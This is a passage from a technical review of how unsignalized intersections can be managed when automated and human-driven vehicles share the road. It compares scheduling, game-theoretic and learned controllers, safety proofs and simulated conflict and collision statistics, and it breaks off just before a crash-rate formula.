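A revised version of *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* adds a third type of vehicle, unconnected human-driven vehicles, whose drivers can't announce their route or receive instructions. It reports average travel times 5% to 65% shorter than with the comparison methods, depending on the traffic flow.

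That wide range combines very different baselines. In the first version, Zhou and colleagues simulated 15 minutes of traffic at a four-way intersection with one lane per approach and 50% of vehicles controlled. The traffic flow was about 1,000, 1,300 or 1,600 vehicles an hour. They compared their method with three others:

- a traffic signal that ends a green light once it has cleared the accumulated delay in the lane;
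- H-AIM, Sharon and Stone's reservation system;
- a distributed method in which vehicles work out a crossing order from their distances and conflicts.

Reported travel times with the priority queues were 22% to 65% shorter than with the signal or H-AIM, though the lower end is 5% in the paper's conclusion. The distributed method also worked well at the two lower flows, but at 1,600 vehicles an hour, travel times were up to 34% shorter with the priority queues than with the distributed method.

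The largest gains are therefore over systems in which human drivers wait at traffic lights. H-AIM was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for human drivers without a radio or screen. Some of the improvement may come from this equipment and from the assumption that drivers obey the screen. The simulations also assume that every radio message arrives on time. The first version tests only 50% penetration, so its results don't show how the benefit changes as the controlled share rises.

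### Adjusting to how cooperative a driver seems

The methods so far predict arrivals mainly from position and speed. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, also estimate what each driver wants. They describe the intersection as a game in which every vehicle tries to maximise its own utility:

$$u_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left( \alpha_i\, r_{s,i}^t + \beta_i \sum_{j \ne i} r_{g,ij}^t \right)$$

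The first reward, $r_{s,i}$, depends only on the vehicle's own progress and comfort. The second, $r_{g,ij}$, is the difference between the times at which vehicles $i$ and $j$ would reach the point where their paths cross. If one would arrive in 3 seconds and the other in 2.5, the difference is half a second, so the reward is small. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the controller plans eight steps ahead.

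The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how much the driver cares about getting through the intersection and avoiding conflicts, respectively. At each step, the controller compares a human driver's predicted and actual behavior, then adjusts the weights. If a driver accelerates when the controller predicted braking, it treats that driver as more aggressive in the next plan and slows the controlled vehicles nearby.

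Fang and colleagues call this an adaptive potential game. In a potential game, any change of action that benefits the player making it also raises a shared score. When the controller finds the actions with the highest score, no vehicle can do better by changing its own action alone. A human driver then has no reason to depart from the plan, if the controller has estimated the driver's preferences correctly. The controller also gives more weight to vehicles that strongly affect the others, such as those already inside the intersection.

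Fang and colleagues simulated about eight vehicles at a time approaching an intersection without signals. The simulated human drivers were aggressive, normal or conservative, based on data from an intersection in Shanghai. The researchers ran 100 trials at each penetration rate. A trial succeeded if nobody crashed and every vehicle crossed within 40 seconds.

| Penetration rate | Success with both adjustments | Success without either |
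|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 93% | 79% |
| 50% | 93% | 87% |
| 75% | 97% | 90% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% |

The adjustments helped most when many drivers were human. Small differences in these results may be due to chance, since switching off only the estimates of human preferences lowered success by two percentage points even at 100% penetration, where there were no human drivers whose preferences could be estimated.

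The new method had a collision rate of 1% at 37.5% and 50% penetration, and zero at higher penetration. Six other methods had rates of 5% to 23% at 37.5%. The comparison may favour the new method because the simulated human drivers also choose their actions by playing a game, and real drivers may not fit this model as well.

### The field test

Fang and colleagues also tested the method at a site called Tongji Small Town, using five to twelve vehicles, of which two or three were real controlled cars. Most of the human-driven vehicles were virtual. A computer placed them in the same digital scene as the real cars, which reacted to them as if they were physically present. The method computed new actions ten times a second, and safety drivers could take over at any time.

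For comparison, a start-up's commercial driving software first controlled two real cars at an intersection while an experienced human drove a third vehicle. All three vehicles accelerated for about 8 seconds, then braked abruptly and blocked each other. The human driver left first. The two automated cars stayed stopped until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

Fang and colleagues then used their own method and added three virtual human-driven vehicles. The controller had planned for one of these to yield, but it kept accelerating, so the controller slowed a real car to let it through. The human driver considered accelerating, but noticed several vehicles approaching fast and followed the recommended speed instead. All the vehicles crossed without a deadlock.

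Fang and colleagues describe one run with each controller at the intersection and give neither the total number of runs nor a success rate. The human driver received speed recommendations only in the second run, so the software was not the only difference between the two. The field test shows that the method can control real cars in real time, but not how often it prevents a deadlock or a crash.

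### Timetables and learned policies

Learned policies do most of their computing during training, so each decision needs only a quick calculation. A scheduler needs no training but has to solve a new problem whenever traffic changes. The time this takes varies widely between methods. Faris and colleagues' exact optimisation needed minutes for five vehicles, while the computation in Zhou and colleagues' priority queues grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

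Schedulers also depend more directly on prediction than Wang and colleagues' learned policy does. An error in a predicted arrival time becomes an error in the timetable, and a wide arrival window wastes capacity. The learned policy never calculates when a human driver will arrive, but it was trained with simulated drivers and may perform poorly if real ones behave differently. Engineers can replace a scheduler's prediction formula without changing the rest of the system, whereas a learned policy might need retraining.

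The clearest advantage of a timetable is that a program can check it before any vehicle acts, confirming that any two vehicles with conflicting paths have the required gap between them. A neural network that outputs Stop or Go doesn't provide a schedule of crossing times to check, so engineers have to test it in many situations or add a rule that can override it.

But passing the check doesn't make a timetable safer in practice. In Klimke and colleagues' simulations, the planner left gaps of less than a second more often than the learned policy did. The check also covers only arrivals within the range the controller allows for. A driver who speeds up enough to arrive earlier can still reach the intersection while a controlled vehicle is crossing, unless the controller also follows rules for the worst case.

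## Guaranteeing safety when a human driver may do something unexpected

Under a worst-case rule, a controlled vehicle enters the intersection only if no human driver acting within stated limits could cause a collision there. This is stricter than making conflicts rare. Simulations can show that collisions are rare but not that they are impossible, because they cover only the situations that arose in the runs. After 100 trials without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Even one collision per million crossings would mean a crash about every 50 days at an intersection that 20,000 vehicles cross each day.

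A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has simulated. If a driver breaks an assumption, it offers no protection.

### What a proof has to assume about drivers

No controller could guarantee safety if there were no limits on what human drivers might do, since a driver could steer into even a stationary vehicle. If cars could accelerate without limit, a driver 100 metres away might reach the intersection at any moment. If drivers could take any length of time to react, a controlled vehicle could never safely brake in front of one.

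Researchers can choose which limits on human drivers' behavior to assume. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) keeps traffic lights for human drivers and assumes that they obey the lights. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues, 2016) uses no lights and lets human drivers enter at any time, but assumes that their speed and acceleration stay within a known range.

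| Assumption about human drivers | Liu and colleagues | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most the speed limit | Between a known minimum and maximum |
| Acceleration and braking | They can brake at a known rate | Always within a known range |
| Reaction time | At most a known maximum | Not needed, because no vehicle follows another |
| Priority | They stop at red, and at amber if they can | None, but they don't hit each other |
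| Route | Turn signals show it | Known in advance |

Liu and colleagues also assume that human drivers keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They point out that if drivers didn't, even an intersection with only human drivers would be unsafe.

### Stopping for a driver who enters out of turn

A vehicle that travels at speed $v$, reacts after $t$ seconds and then brakes at rate $b$ needs a stopping distance of

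$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A vehicle travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) and braking at 4.5 m/s² stops in about 19 metres. One second of reaction time adds 13 metres. An automated vehicle could react faster, perhaps in 0.2 seconds.

| Speed | Braking alone | With 0.2 s to react | With 1 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 7 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 13 m | 21 m |
| 13 m/s | 19 m | 21 m | 32 m |
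| 15 m/s | 25 m | 28 m | 40 m |

At 13 metres per second, a 30-metre control zone is long enough to stop a vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds, but slightly too short for one that takes a second to react. If a wet road halves the braking rate, even the vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 40 metres.

Suppose the paths of a controlled car and a human-driven car share a 2-metre-long patch of road that begins 8 metres past each entrance. The controlled car has priority and is approaching at 13 metres per second. The human driver is stopped at the other entrance but suddenly accelerates at 2.6 m/s², which takes them to the patch in 2.5 seconds. The controlled car always has a safe option. If it is more than about 21 metres from the patch, it can stop in time. If it is closer, it can keep going and clear the patch within 2.2 seconds, before the human driver arrives.

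A driver who is already moving is more dangerous. Suppose the human driver rolls up to the entrance at 5 m/s, as if about to stop, then accelerates when the controlled car is 15 metres from the patch. The human-driven car occupies the patch from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds after it starts accelerating. If the controlled car holds its speed, it is on the patch until 1.7 seconds, so the two collide. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it reaches the patch after 1.4 seconds, still moving at 7.6 m/s, and they also collide. The controlled car could have avoided the collision only by slowing down before the human driver accelerated.

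Learned methods usually rely on emergency braking when a human driver does something unexpected. Wang and colleagues' policy chooses Go or Stop once a second. If a vehicle travelling at 13 metres per second receives Go at the edge of the control zone, it is only 17 metres from the intersection entrance at the next decision, too close to obey a Stop with normal braking. Their override rule wouldn't help until the human driver had entered the intersection.

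The simulator can hide the remaining danger. By default, a passenger car in SUMO can brake at 9 m/s² in an emergency, twice its normal rate. At that rate, the controlled car in the example would stop after 12 metres and avoid the collision. A low collision rate in simulation may therefore result as much from strong, reliable brakes as from good decisions.

### Traffic lights that wait for drivers who cannot stop

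Liu and colleagues build the stopping distance into the traffic lights. Roadside sensors track the human-driven vehicles, while controlled vehicles request permission to cross by radio. In each short time slot, the controller does the following:

1. It lists the "uncertain" human drivers, who have a green light and might be unable to stop if it changed.
2. It considers the controlled vehicles' requests, starting with the vehicle closest to the intersection. It grants a request only if the path conflicts with no uncertain driver and no vehicle that already has permission. A vehicle keeps its permission until it has left the intersection.
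3. It chooses which human drivers to let through. A driver can go if the path is free, or if a controlled vehicle behind already has permission and would otherwise be stuck.
4. It sets the lights to match. An amber light stays on until every driver who is too close to stop has gone through.

With the figures above, a driver at 13 metres per second cannot stop before the entrance from less than 32 metres away, plus an allowance for the size of the vehicle.

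Controlled vehicles must also protect the human drivers behind them. Liu and colleagues assume that controlled vehicles can brake harder than human-driven ones, but forbid them to brake that hard when a human driver is following. A controlled vehicle with a human driver behind it therefore needs a longer gap when it follows another controlled vehicle, which may brake harder than it can. From 13 metres per second, a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² stops in 12 metres, while a follower limited to 4.5 m/s² needs 19 metres.

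Their theorem assumes that the intersection and approach area start empty, that every vehicle enters this area at a safe distance from the one ahead, and that everyone follows the rules. All vehicles then stay safe at all later times. The proof shows that the controller never gives permission to vehicles on conflicting paths, and that a controlled vehicle that is safe in one time slot can always stay safe in the next by braking. The result is certain under these assumptions, but it doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

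Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case reduces throughput, but they give no figures. Their formula for finding uncertain drivers assumes that each is travelling at the speed limit or faster. If the limit is 13 metres per second, a driver approaching at 5 metres per second is treated as unable to stop from 32 metres away, although the driver needs only 8 metres. The controller therefore blocks conflicting paths almost five seconds earlier than necessary.

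This design doesn't work without traffic lights. *Mixed Traffic* (2025) guarantees safety without relying on a particular model of human driving, but it also uses lights to set the crossing times.

### Overriding drivers only when necessary

Ahn and colleagues' method needs no traffic lights. Their controlled vehicles have human drivers, but a central computer, the supervisor, can take over the accelerator and brake. It does so only when a driver's current action would leave no guaranteed way to avoid a collision. The same test could check commands from an automated vehicle's policy.

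Every tenth of a second, the supervisor performs this test:

1. It measures all vehicles and, allowing for measurement errors, works out the range of positions and speeds each could have.
2. It predicts where the controlled vehicles will be at the next step if their drivers carry on as they are.
3. For each uncontrolled vehicle, it calculates the earliest possible entry and the latest possible exit. Controlled vehicles must stay out of the intersection for the whole time between them.
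4. For each controlled vehicle, it calculates the earliest and latest possible entry and the time needed to cross.
5. It looks for a timetable in which every controlled vehicle can enter and leave without overlapping with another vehicle's time.
6. If it finds one, the drivers carry on and the supervisor stores the timetable as a backup. If it finds none, it overrides the drivers and follows the backup from the previous step.

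Ahn and colleagues prove that a timetable exists if and only if the controlled vehicles can avoid a collision whatever the uncontrolled drivers do within their limits. If a safe timetable exists at the start, the supervisor always has one later. New measurements can only narrow the range of possible arrivals, so they can't make the backup unsafe.

*Supervisory Control for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Colombo and Del Vecchio, 2014) illustrates the drawback of requiring this certainty with an example in which five vehicles approach a shared area 3 metres long. In this simplified model, they can change speed instantly. Controlled vehicles travel at 3 to 15 metres per second and uncontrolled ones at 6 to 12.

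| Vehicle | Distance from the area | Earliest entry | Latest entry or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, controlled | 6 m | 0.4 s | must enter by 2 s |
| B, controlled | 30 m | 2 s | must enter by 10 s |
| C, controlled | 45 m | 3 s | must enter by 15 s |
| H1, uncontrolled | 24 m | 2 s | may leave as late as 4.5 s |
| H2, uncontrolled | 48 m | 4 s | may leave as late as 8.5 s |

A crosses immediately. B could arrive at second 2, but H1 might be in the area until second 4.5. H2 might have arrived by then, so B has to wait until second 8.5, and C follows at second 8.7. B is delayed by 6.5 seconds, although H1 and H2 each need at most half a second to cross.

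New measurements can recover much of this time. If H1 drives at its top speed, it leaves the area by second 2.25. B has slowed down in case it has to wait until second 8.5, but it can be as close as 19 metres from the area. B can now speed up, enter at second 3.5 and leave at second 3.7, before H2 could possibly arrive.

Checking every crossing order takes too long when there are many controlled vehicles, so Ahn and colleagues also designed a faster supervisor. It allows every controlled vehicle as much crossing time as the slowest one could need, which means it may override drivers earlier than necessary. With twelve controlled and two uncontrolled vehicles, its longest calculation took 0.033 seconds, while the exact version, which checks every order, couldn't finish within 0.1 seconds.

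Ahn and colleagues tested the exact supervisor with three model cars on a 6-by-6-metre laboratory track. The supervisor could override two of the cars, and a person drove the third. In 509 recorded trajectories, no two cars were in the intersection at the same time. In 15 of these (about 3%), however, the supervisor found no safe option and the cars had to stop, because actual errors exceeded the limits it assumed. The researchers had left out the largest errors when setting those limits so that they could start the tests in such a small space.

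The supervisor also lets only one vehicle into the intersection at a time, even when two right-turning vehicles couldn't collide. It doesn't prevent rear-end collisions.

### When the safe choice is always to wait

The loss of throughput depends heavily on the limits researchers assume for human drivers. In Ahn and colleagues' simulations, uncontrolled drivers never accelerate or brake at more than 0.5 m/s² and never go slower than 1.39 m/s. Real drivers often brake much harder.

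A driver travelling at 10 metres per second is 50 metres from a shared area 5 metres long. Within those limits, the driver could be in the area between seconds 4.5 and 6.6. If the driver can accelerate and brake at up to 2.5 m/s², this window runs from second 3.8 to second 29. With 2 seconds per vehicle and half of the vehicles controlled, the rough capacity formula for scheduled crossings gives about 1,180 vehicles an hour for the first window and about 250 for the second. Updated measurements would reduce this loss.

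If the driver may also stop, the window has no end. A controlled vehicle can then cross only if it is certain to clear the area before the driver could arrive. When the driver is stopped at the entrance and could start at any moment, a strict worst-case rule may never let the controlled vehicle go, even if the driver is waiting for it. The 2014 paper avoids this problem by assuming that vehicles never stop, which rules out the normal behaviour at a four-way stop.

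In *Supervisory Control for Collision Avoidance in Vehicular Networks Using Discrete Event Abstractions*, Dallal, Colombo and colleagues require a supervisor to prevent collisions and ensure that all vehicles eventually cross. Without the second requirement, a supervisor could prevent collisions by keeping every vehicle waiting forever, which would make it useless.

One way to reduce waiting is to accept a small, stated risk. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) takes this approach to driving in general, using a statistical method called conformal calibration. Researchers compare the predicted and actual distances to other road users over many recorded drives, then choose a safety margin that would have been large enough in, for example, 95% of them. On a new drive, the margin will be large enough with at least about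 that probability, even if the prediction model is poor.

This guarantee holds only if the new drive is statistically like the recorded ones. It could fail if human drivers learn that controlled vehicles always give way and start to drive more aggressively. Certifying a very small risk also takes a lot of data, about a million recorded drives for a failure rate of one in a million.

Another approach is to be cautious only while the driver's behaviour is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of the remaining safety margin that must stay above zero. The basic condition is

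$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If $h$ is 10 metres and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a vehicle may close the gap at up to 5 metres per second. If uncertainty about the other vehicle could add 2 metres per second to the closing speed, the limit drops to 3. It rises again as the driver's behaviour becomes clearer.

*Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) also relies on updated predictions. Its planner for an automated vehicle adjusts a penalty around the shared area based on whether it predicts other vehicles will be there. A single calculation then determines whether to wait and how to drive. Such methods let a vehicle use openings that a fixed worst-case rule would miss, but their safety depends on how well they estimate uncertainty.

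A controlled vehicle can also be slightly assertive to show a hesitant driver that it intends to cross. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) treats the vehicle's movement as a signal that can change what a human driver expects. The method calculates how strong the signal should be and the minimum level of trust at which the signal can influence the driver. In simulations, it made human drivers cross more cautiously and improved safety and traffic flow. According to the paper, approaches based on game theory can lose their influence over time and may seem manipulative.

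A controlled vehicle can be assertive and still be able to stop. At 2 metres per second it can stop in less than a metre, so it can creep almost up to the shared area and enter only when the human driver has clearly yielded.

Cautious vehicles can still block one another. In *CoSafe*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that vehicles acting separately can't reliably resolve conflicts between decisions that are individually reasonable but incompatible. In their system, roadside units monitor the whole scene and can intervene in several vehicles at once.

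Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, also coordinate how vehicles respond when a pedestrian unexpectedly enters the road. The vehicle that detects the pedestrian switches to an emergency mode, and the other vehicles get new plans. All the vehicles in their study are automated. In mixed traffic, a controller could respond the same way to a human driver who enters the intersection out of turn, but it could give new plans only to the vehicles it controls.

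## Conflict and collision rates as the controlled share rises

Most studies of mixed traffic don't prove that collisions are impossible. They count how often something goes wrong in simulation and compare the counts at different penetration rates. But they don't all count the same thing:

- An overridden decision occurs when a controlled vehicle's policy chooses Go and a fixed rule keeps the vehicle at the entrance.
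- A near miss occurs when two vehicles come within a chosen time of colliding, or use the same spot within a chosen time of each other.
- A collision occurs when the simulator registers that two vehicles have touched or, with some settings, that they have come too close.

The conflict rate is the share of decisions that the rule overrides. An overridden decision is harmless in itself because the vehicle stays at the entrance, so the rate measures how much the policy relies on the rule and is a poor measure of how dangerous the intersection is. It also excludes human drivers, so a collision between two of them would not change it.

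### One policy, two conflict rates

Suppose controlled vehicles make 100 decisions, 70 of them Stop and 30 Go, and the rule overrides 6 of the Go decisions. The conflict rate is 6% of all decisions but 20% of Go decisions. In general,

$$\text{rate per Go decision} = \frac{\text{rate per decision}}{\text{share of decisions that are Go}}$$

The override rate per decision can fall even if the policy gets no better at detecting conflicts. If the same vehicles wait longer and add 100 Stop decisions, the rule still overrides six decisions, but the rate per decision drops from 6% to 3% while the rate per Go decision stays at 20%.

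Wang and colleagues report a conflict rate of about 6% at 60% penetration, under 4% at 80% and under 3% at 100%. To calculate the rate, they divide by the number of decisions in one place and by the number of controlled vehicles in the control zone in another. Each vehicle in the zone decides once a second, so the two definitions agree if the vehicles are counted every second, but not if each is counted once per visit, because a vehicle that waits for 20 seconds makes 20 decisions. Wang and colleagues track the rate step by step through a run, which suggests that they counted every second.

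The number of overrides at the intersection falls less than the override rate does, because there are more controlled vehicles to override. If each controlled vehicle in a group of 100 vehicles makes one decision, a 6% rate at 60% penetration gives 3.6 overrides, and a 3% rate at 100% penetration gives 3. The number of overrides falls by a sixth, although the rate halves.

### A rerun with much higher rates

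Islam and Li reran Wang and colleagues' method alongside their own on a network of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. They ran ten simulations at each penetration rate and measured the second half of each 1,000-second run. They define the conflict rate as the share of Go decisions that the rule overrides.

| Penetration rate | Wang and colleagues' own result, % of decisions | Rerun of their method, % of Go decisions | Islam and Li's method, % of Go decisions |
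|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | – | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| 50% | – | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| 60% | about 6 | 22.1 | 8.3 |
| 70% | – | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| 80% | under 4 | 15.3 | 7.3 |
| 90% | – | 20.6 | 2.9 |
| 100% | under 3 | – | – |

In the rerun, the method's conflict rate was between 15% and 24%, with no steady fall.

The different denominators could explain much of the gap. The two sets of results would agree if Go made up 27% of decisions at 60% penetration and 26% or a little less at 80%. These shares are plausible because a vehicle waiting in a queue may choose Stop many times before it crosses. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, the learned policy chose Go in roughly a third of its decisions. Both sets of results also fall by about a third between 60% and 80% penetration.

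Counting only Go decisions in the denominator, rather than all decisions, is a weaker explanation for the rerun's rise to 20.6% at 90% penetration. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a rate of 3% to 4% of all decisions at that penetration, so Go decisions would have to drop to between 15% and 19% of the total to produce the rerun's figure.

The reason may be that one of the older method's policies turned out badly by chance, since Islam and Li trained a separate policy for each penetration rate. Ten simulations wouldn't reveal this, because all ten would use the same policy. The longest starvation in the rerun was also longer at 90% penetration (375 seconds) than at 70% (272 seconds), as one would expect from a poor policy.

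The roads also differ, as Wang and colleagues trained their policy on four intersections, while the 18 in the rerun have more varied layouts. In a larger network, vehicles released from one intersection can arrive at the next in groups, and some intersections may have few controlled vehicles at times. Islam and Li may also have tuned their own method more carefully. Calculating both rates from the same runs would show how much of the gap these other causes explain.

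Islam and Li's own method did much better at high penetration. They suggest that behaviour at the intersection becomes more predictable when more vehicles follow the same policy, which makes conflicts easier to avoid. The method's conflict rate didn't fall steadily either, rising between 40% and 50% penetration and again between 70% and 80%.

Their headline 86% reduction in conflicts compares the two methods with 90% of vehicles controlled, where the older method did unusually badly. The reduction was 52% with 80% of vehicles controlled, 14% with 50% and only 5% with 40%. The threat score they added to the reward therefore made little difference when at least half of the drivers were human.

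### Measuring near misses

Real collisions are too rare for engineers to learn much from a few days of observation, so they often count near misses instead. The measures they use are called surrogate safety measures. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at intersections with signals, describes three common ones:

- Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two vehicles collide if both keep their current path and speed.
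- Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.
- Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the gentlest braking that would still prevent a collision.

Suppose car A is crossing a shared patch of road and will leave it in 1.5 seconds. Car B is 12 metres from the patch and travelling at 10 metres per second, so it would arrive while A is still there, and the TTC is 1.2 seconds. The DRAC is 2.7 m/s², the braking that would delay B just enough to avoid a collision. If B's driver brakes harder and reaches the patch after 2.3 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

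*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses both time-to-collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) because TTC is a prediction that can change from moment to moment, while PET is measured from the vehicles' actual movements.

The two measures can give conflicting results for vehicles that a controller has scheduled. In the earlier reservation example, one car reached a tile 0.2 seconds after another had left it, a PET that would be alarming between two human drivers. But once the second car had slowed to match its reservation, the two were no longer on course to collide, so they had no TTC. A study that counts only low TTCs would miss this encounter, and one that counts low PETs would treat it as dangerous even though the controller had planned it.

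### Near misses from 0% to 100% penetration

Karbasi and O'Hern (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, counted near misses at a simulated intersection without signals. The intersection had two lanes on each road link and a 50 km/h speed limit. They raised the share of automated vehicles from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and tested traffic flows of 1,200, 1,500 and 1,800 vehicles an hour.

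These automated vehicles differed from the human-driven ones mainly in keeping shorter gaps and making no random errors in speed. No controller set their crossing times, so the results show what automated driving might do for safety without coordination between vehicles.

The table gives the results when both types of vehicle used SUMO's default car-following model. The "scaled" column shows the share of human-driven vehicles multiplied by 524, the number of crossing near misses at 1,800 vehicles an hour with only human drivers.

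| Automated share | Crossing, 1,200 vehicles/h | Crossing, 1,500 vehicles/h | Crossing, 1,800 vehicles/h | Scaled, 1,800 vehicles/h | Rear-end, 1,800 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 137 | 211 | 524 | 524 | 0 |
| 20% | 114 | 143 | 428 | 419 | 54 |
| 40% | 92 | 112 | 267 | 314 | 59 |
| 60% | 63 | 70 | 168 | 210 | 46 |
| 80% | 37 | 40 | 101 | 105 | 45 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crossing near misses fell with each increase in the automated share and disappeared at 100%. But Karbasi and O'Hern used a stricter standard for human drivers. They counted a near miss when the time to collision (TTC) was 1.5 seconds or less for a human-driven vehicle and 0.5 seconds or less for an automated one. They set the lower threshold because automated vehicles accept smaller gaps. A TTC of 1 second therefore counted as a near miss only when a human was driving.

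This difference alone could produce much of the fall. Suppose automated vehicles had as many close encounters as human drivers, all with a TTC between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The count would then fall in proportion to the share of human drivers, as in the "scaled" column, and reach zero at 100% automation. The actual counts are close to that column, and the counts at the two lower flows follow a similar pattern.

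They would also follow it if automated vehicles really had no near misses. Recounting with one threshold for every vehicle would distinguish the two explanations. *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024) uses the same two thresholds as this study.

Rear-end near misses are stronger evidence, because they rose despite the more lenient threshold for automated vehicles. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, they rose from none with only human drivers to 59 when 40% of vehicles were automated. Karbasi and O'Hern saw a similar rise on a grid of intersections with signals and suggest that mixing vehicles that keep short gaps with vehicles that keep long ones causes more conflicts. Rear-end near misses were fewer when the automated vehicles used a form of cruise control with radio links and automatic collision avoidance.

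Other researchers have found fewer near misses even when few vehicles are automated. Karbasi and O'Hern attribute the disagreement to different driving models and time-to-collision (TTC) thresholds.

### Collisions on a network of 14 intersections

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) counts collisions in a simulated network of 14 intersections. Controlled vehicles use a learned Stop-or-Go policy at the signal-free intersections, and the other intersections have fixed-time signals. Fan varied the number of signal-free intersections from 4 to 12 and ran 100 simulations of 1,000 seconds for each setting. The collision rate is the percentage of vehicles involved in at least one collision.

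| Penetration rate | 12 signal-free | 10 signal-free | 8 signal-free | 6 signal-free | 4 signal-free | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 1.56% | 1.48% | 3.14% | 3.14% | 6.89% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 1.15% | 1.95% | 2.16% | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 0.79% | 0.63% | 1.27% | 2.48% | 3.92% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 0.59% | 0.88% | 0.75% | 1.06% | 2.82% |

Collision rates were lower at 80% penetration than at 20% for every number of signal-free intersections tested, but they did not always fall as penetration rose. With 12 signal-free intersections, for example, the rate rose slightly between 40% and 60% penetration. Networks with more signal-free intersections usually had fewer collisions. Fan concludes that control by robot vehicles is safer than traditional signals.

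That conclusion depends on the baseline, which Fan doesn't define. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study that Fan co-wrote and that shares its published code, used a baseline with signals at all 14 intersections. The same baseline would fit the table, where collisions generally increase with the number of signals.

But if every intersection in the baseline had signals, the penetration rate should not have affected collisions. Controlled vehicles use the learned policy only at signal-free intersections, and elsewhere they follow the same car-following model as the human drivers. Yet the baseline collision rate fell by 59% between 20% and 80% penetration, almost as much as the 62% fall with 12 signal-free intersections. Either the baseline was not an all-signal network, or the two types of vehicle differed in a way that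 Fan doesn't describe. Such a difference might also explain part of the improvement at the signal-free intersections.

There are two smaller discrepancies. Fan gives the lowest penetration rate as 25% in the text but 20% in the tables, which makes little difference to the trend. The printed reward is stranger:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{flow}} + \beta R_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\quad \beta < 0$$

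$R_{\text{safety}}$ is −1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = -1$, each collision would add 1 to the reward, so training would encourage collisions. This is probably a misprint, since the earlier study subtracts 1 for a conflict, but confirming this would require the code that Fan ran.

### Less traffic and no left turns

Fan repeated the tests with 25% fewer vehicles (5,911 instead of 7,897). Averaged over the 20 combinations of penetration rate and network, the collision rate fell from 1.51% to 1.13%. It rose in seven combinations, six of them at 60% or 80% penetration. The lowest rate was 0.12%, with 12 signal-free intersections and 60% penetration.

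In another test, Fan kept the original amount of traffic but sent every left-turning vehicle straight ahead. The average collision rate fell from 1.51% to 1.25%. But with ten signal-free intersections, the collision rate rose at all four penetration rates, and at 80% penetration it more than doubled, from 0.59% to 1.33%.

The small average improvement is surprising. At a four-way intersection, left turns are involved in 16 of the 20 conflicting pairs of streams, so removing left turns leaves only four pairs. If most of the recorded collisions were between vehicles on crossing paths, collisions should have fallen by much more than 17%, even with the extra straight traffic. Many may instead have been rear-end collisions, which vehicles going straight can have just as easily. Fan doesn't report the types of collision.

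### What the simulator counts as a collision

According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the program by default records a collision whenever the gap between two vehicles on the same road drops below the minimum gap set for the vehicle, normally 2.5 metres, even if the vehicles don't touch. A researcher can change a setting so that only physical contact counts. The developers intended the minimum-gap rule as a check on SUMO's default car-following model, which should never let the gap get so small. Fan used the Intelligent Driver Model for human drivers instead.

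SUMO detects collisions inside an intersection only if the researcher switches on an extra check, and it never detects them at a junction of the type it calls "unregulated". Without the check, two cars could drive through each other in the middle of an intersection without adding to the collision count.

Fan doesn't say which settings the tests used. If the extra check was off, the comparison would favour signal-free intersections, because SUMO wouldn't count collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, which are the most obvious danger there. At signals, drivers often brake and queue, and SUMO would still count any rear-end collisions that followed. Its documentation warns that yellow lights that are too short can cause such collisions, which would then be a result of bad timing in the simulation and not evidence about signals in general.

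With the check on, SUMO may register collisions even when vehicles are behaving as intended. In a 2017 reply on SUMO's mailing list, the developer Jakob explained that this can happen when the lanes inside the intersection are drawn too close together, because the check is very sensitive to their layout. The user he was answering had recorded eight collisions an hour at a single priority junction with about 750 vehicles an hour and no special controller. That is about one collision for every 94 vehicles, so percentages like Fan's can arise without any learned policy.

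Wang and colleagues also use SUMO and assume that its driving models and built-in collision avoidance prevent all collisions, so they report conflicts but no collision rate. Fan's results show that this assumption can be wrong, at least by SUMO's definition of a collision.

### Simulated collisions and real crashes

Traffic engineers measure real crashes per million vehicles entering an intersection. FHWA's *Safety Analysis*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives the formula:

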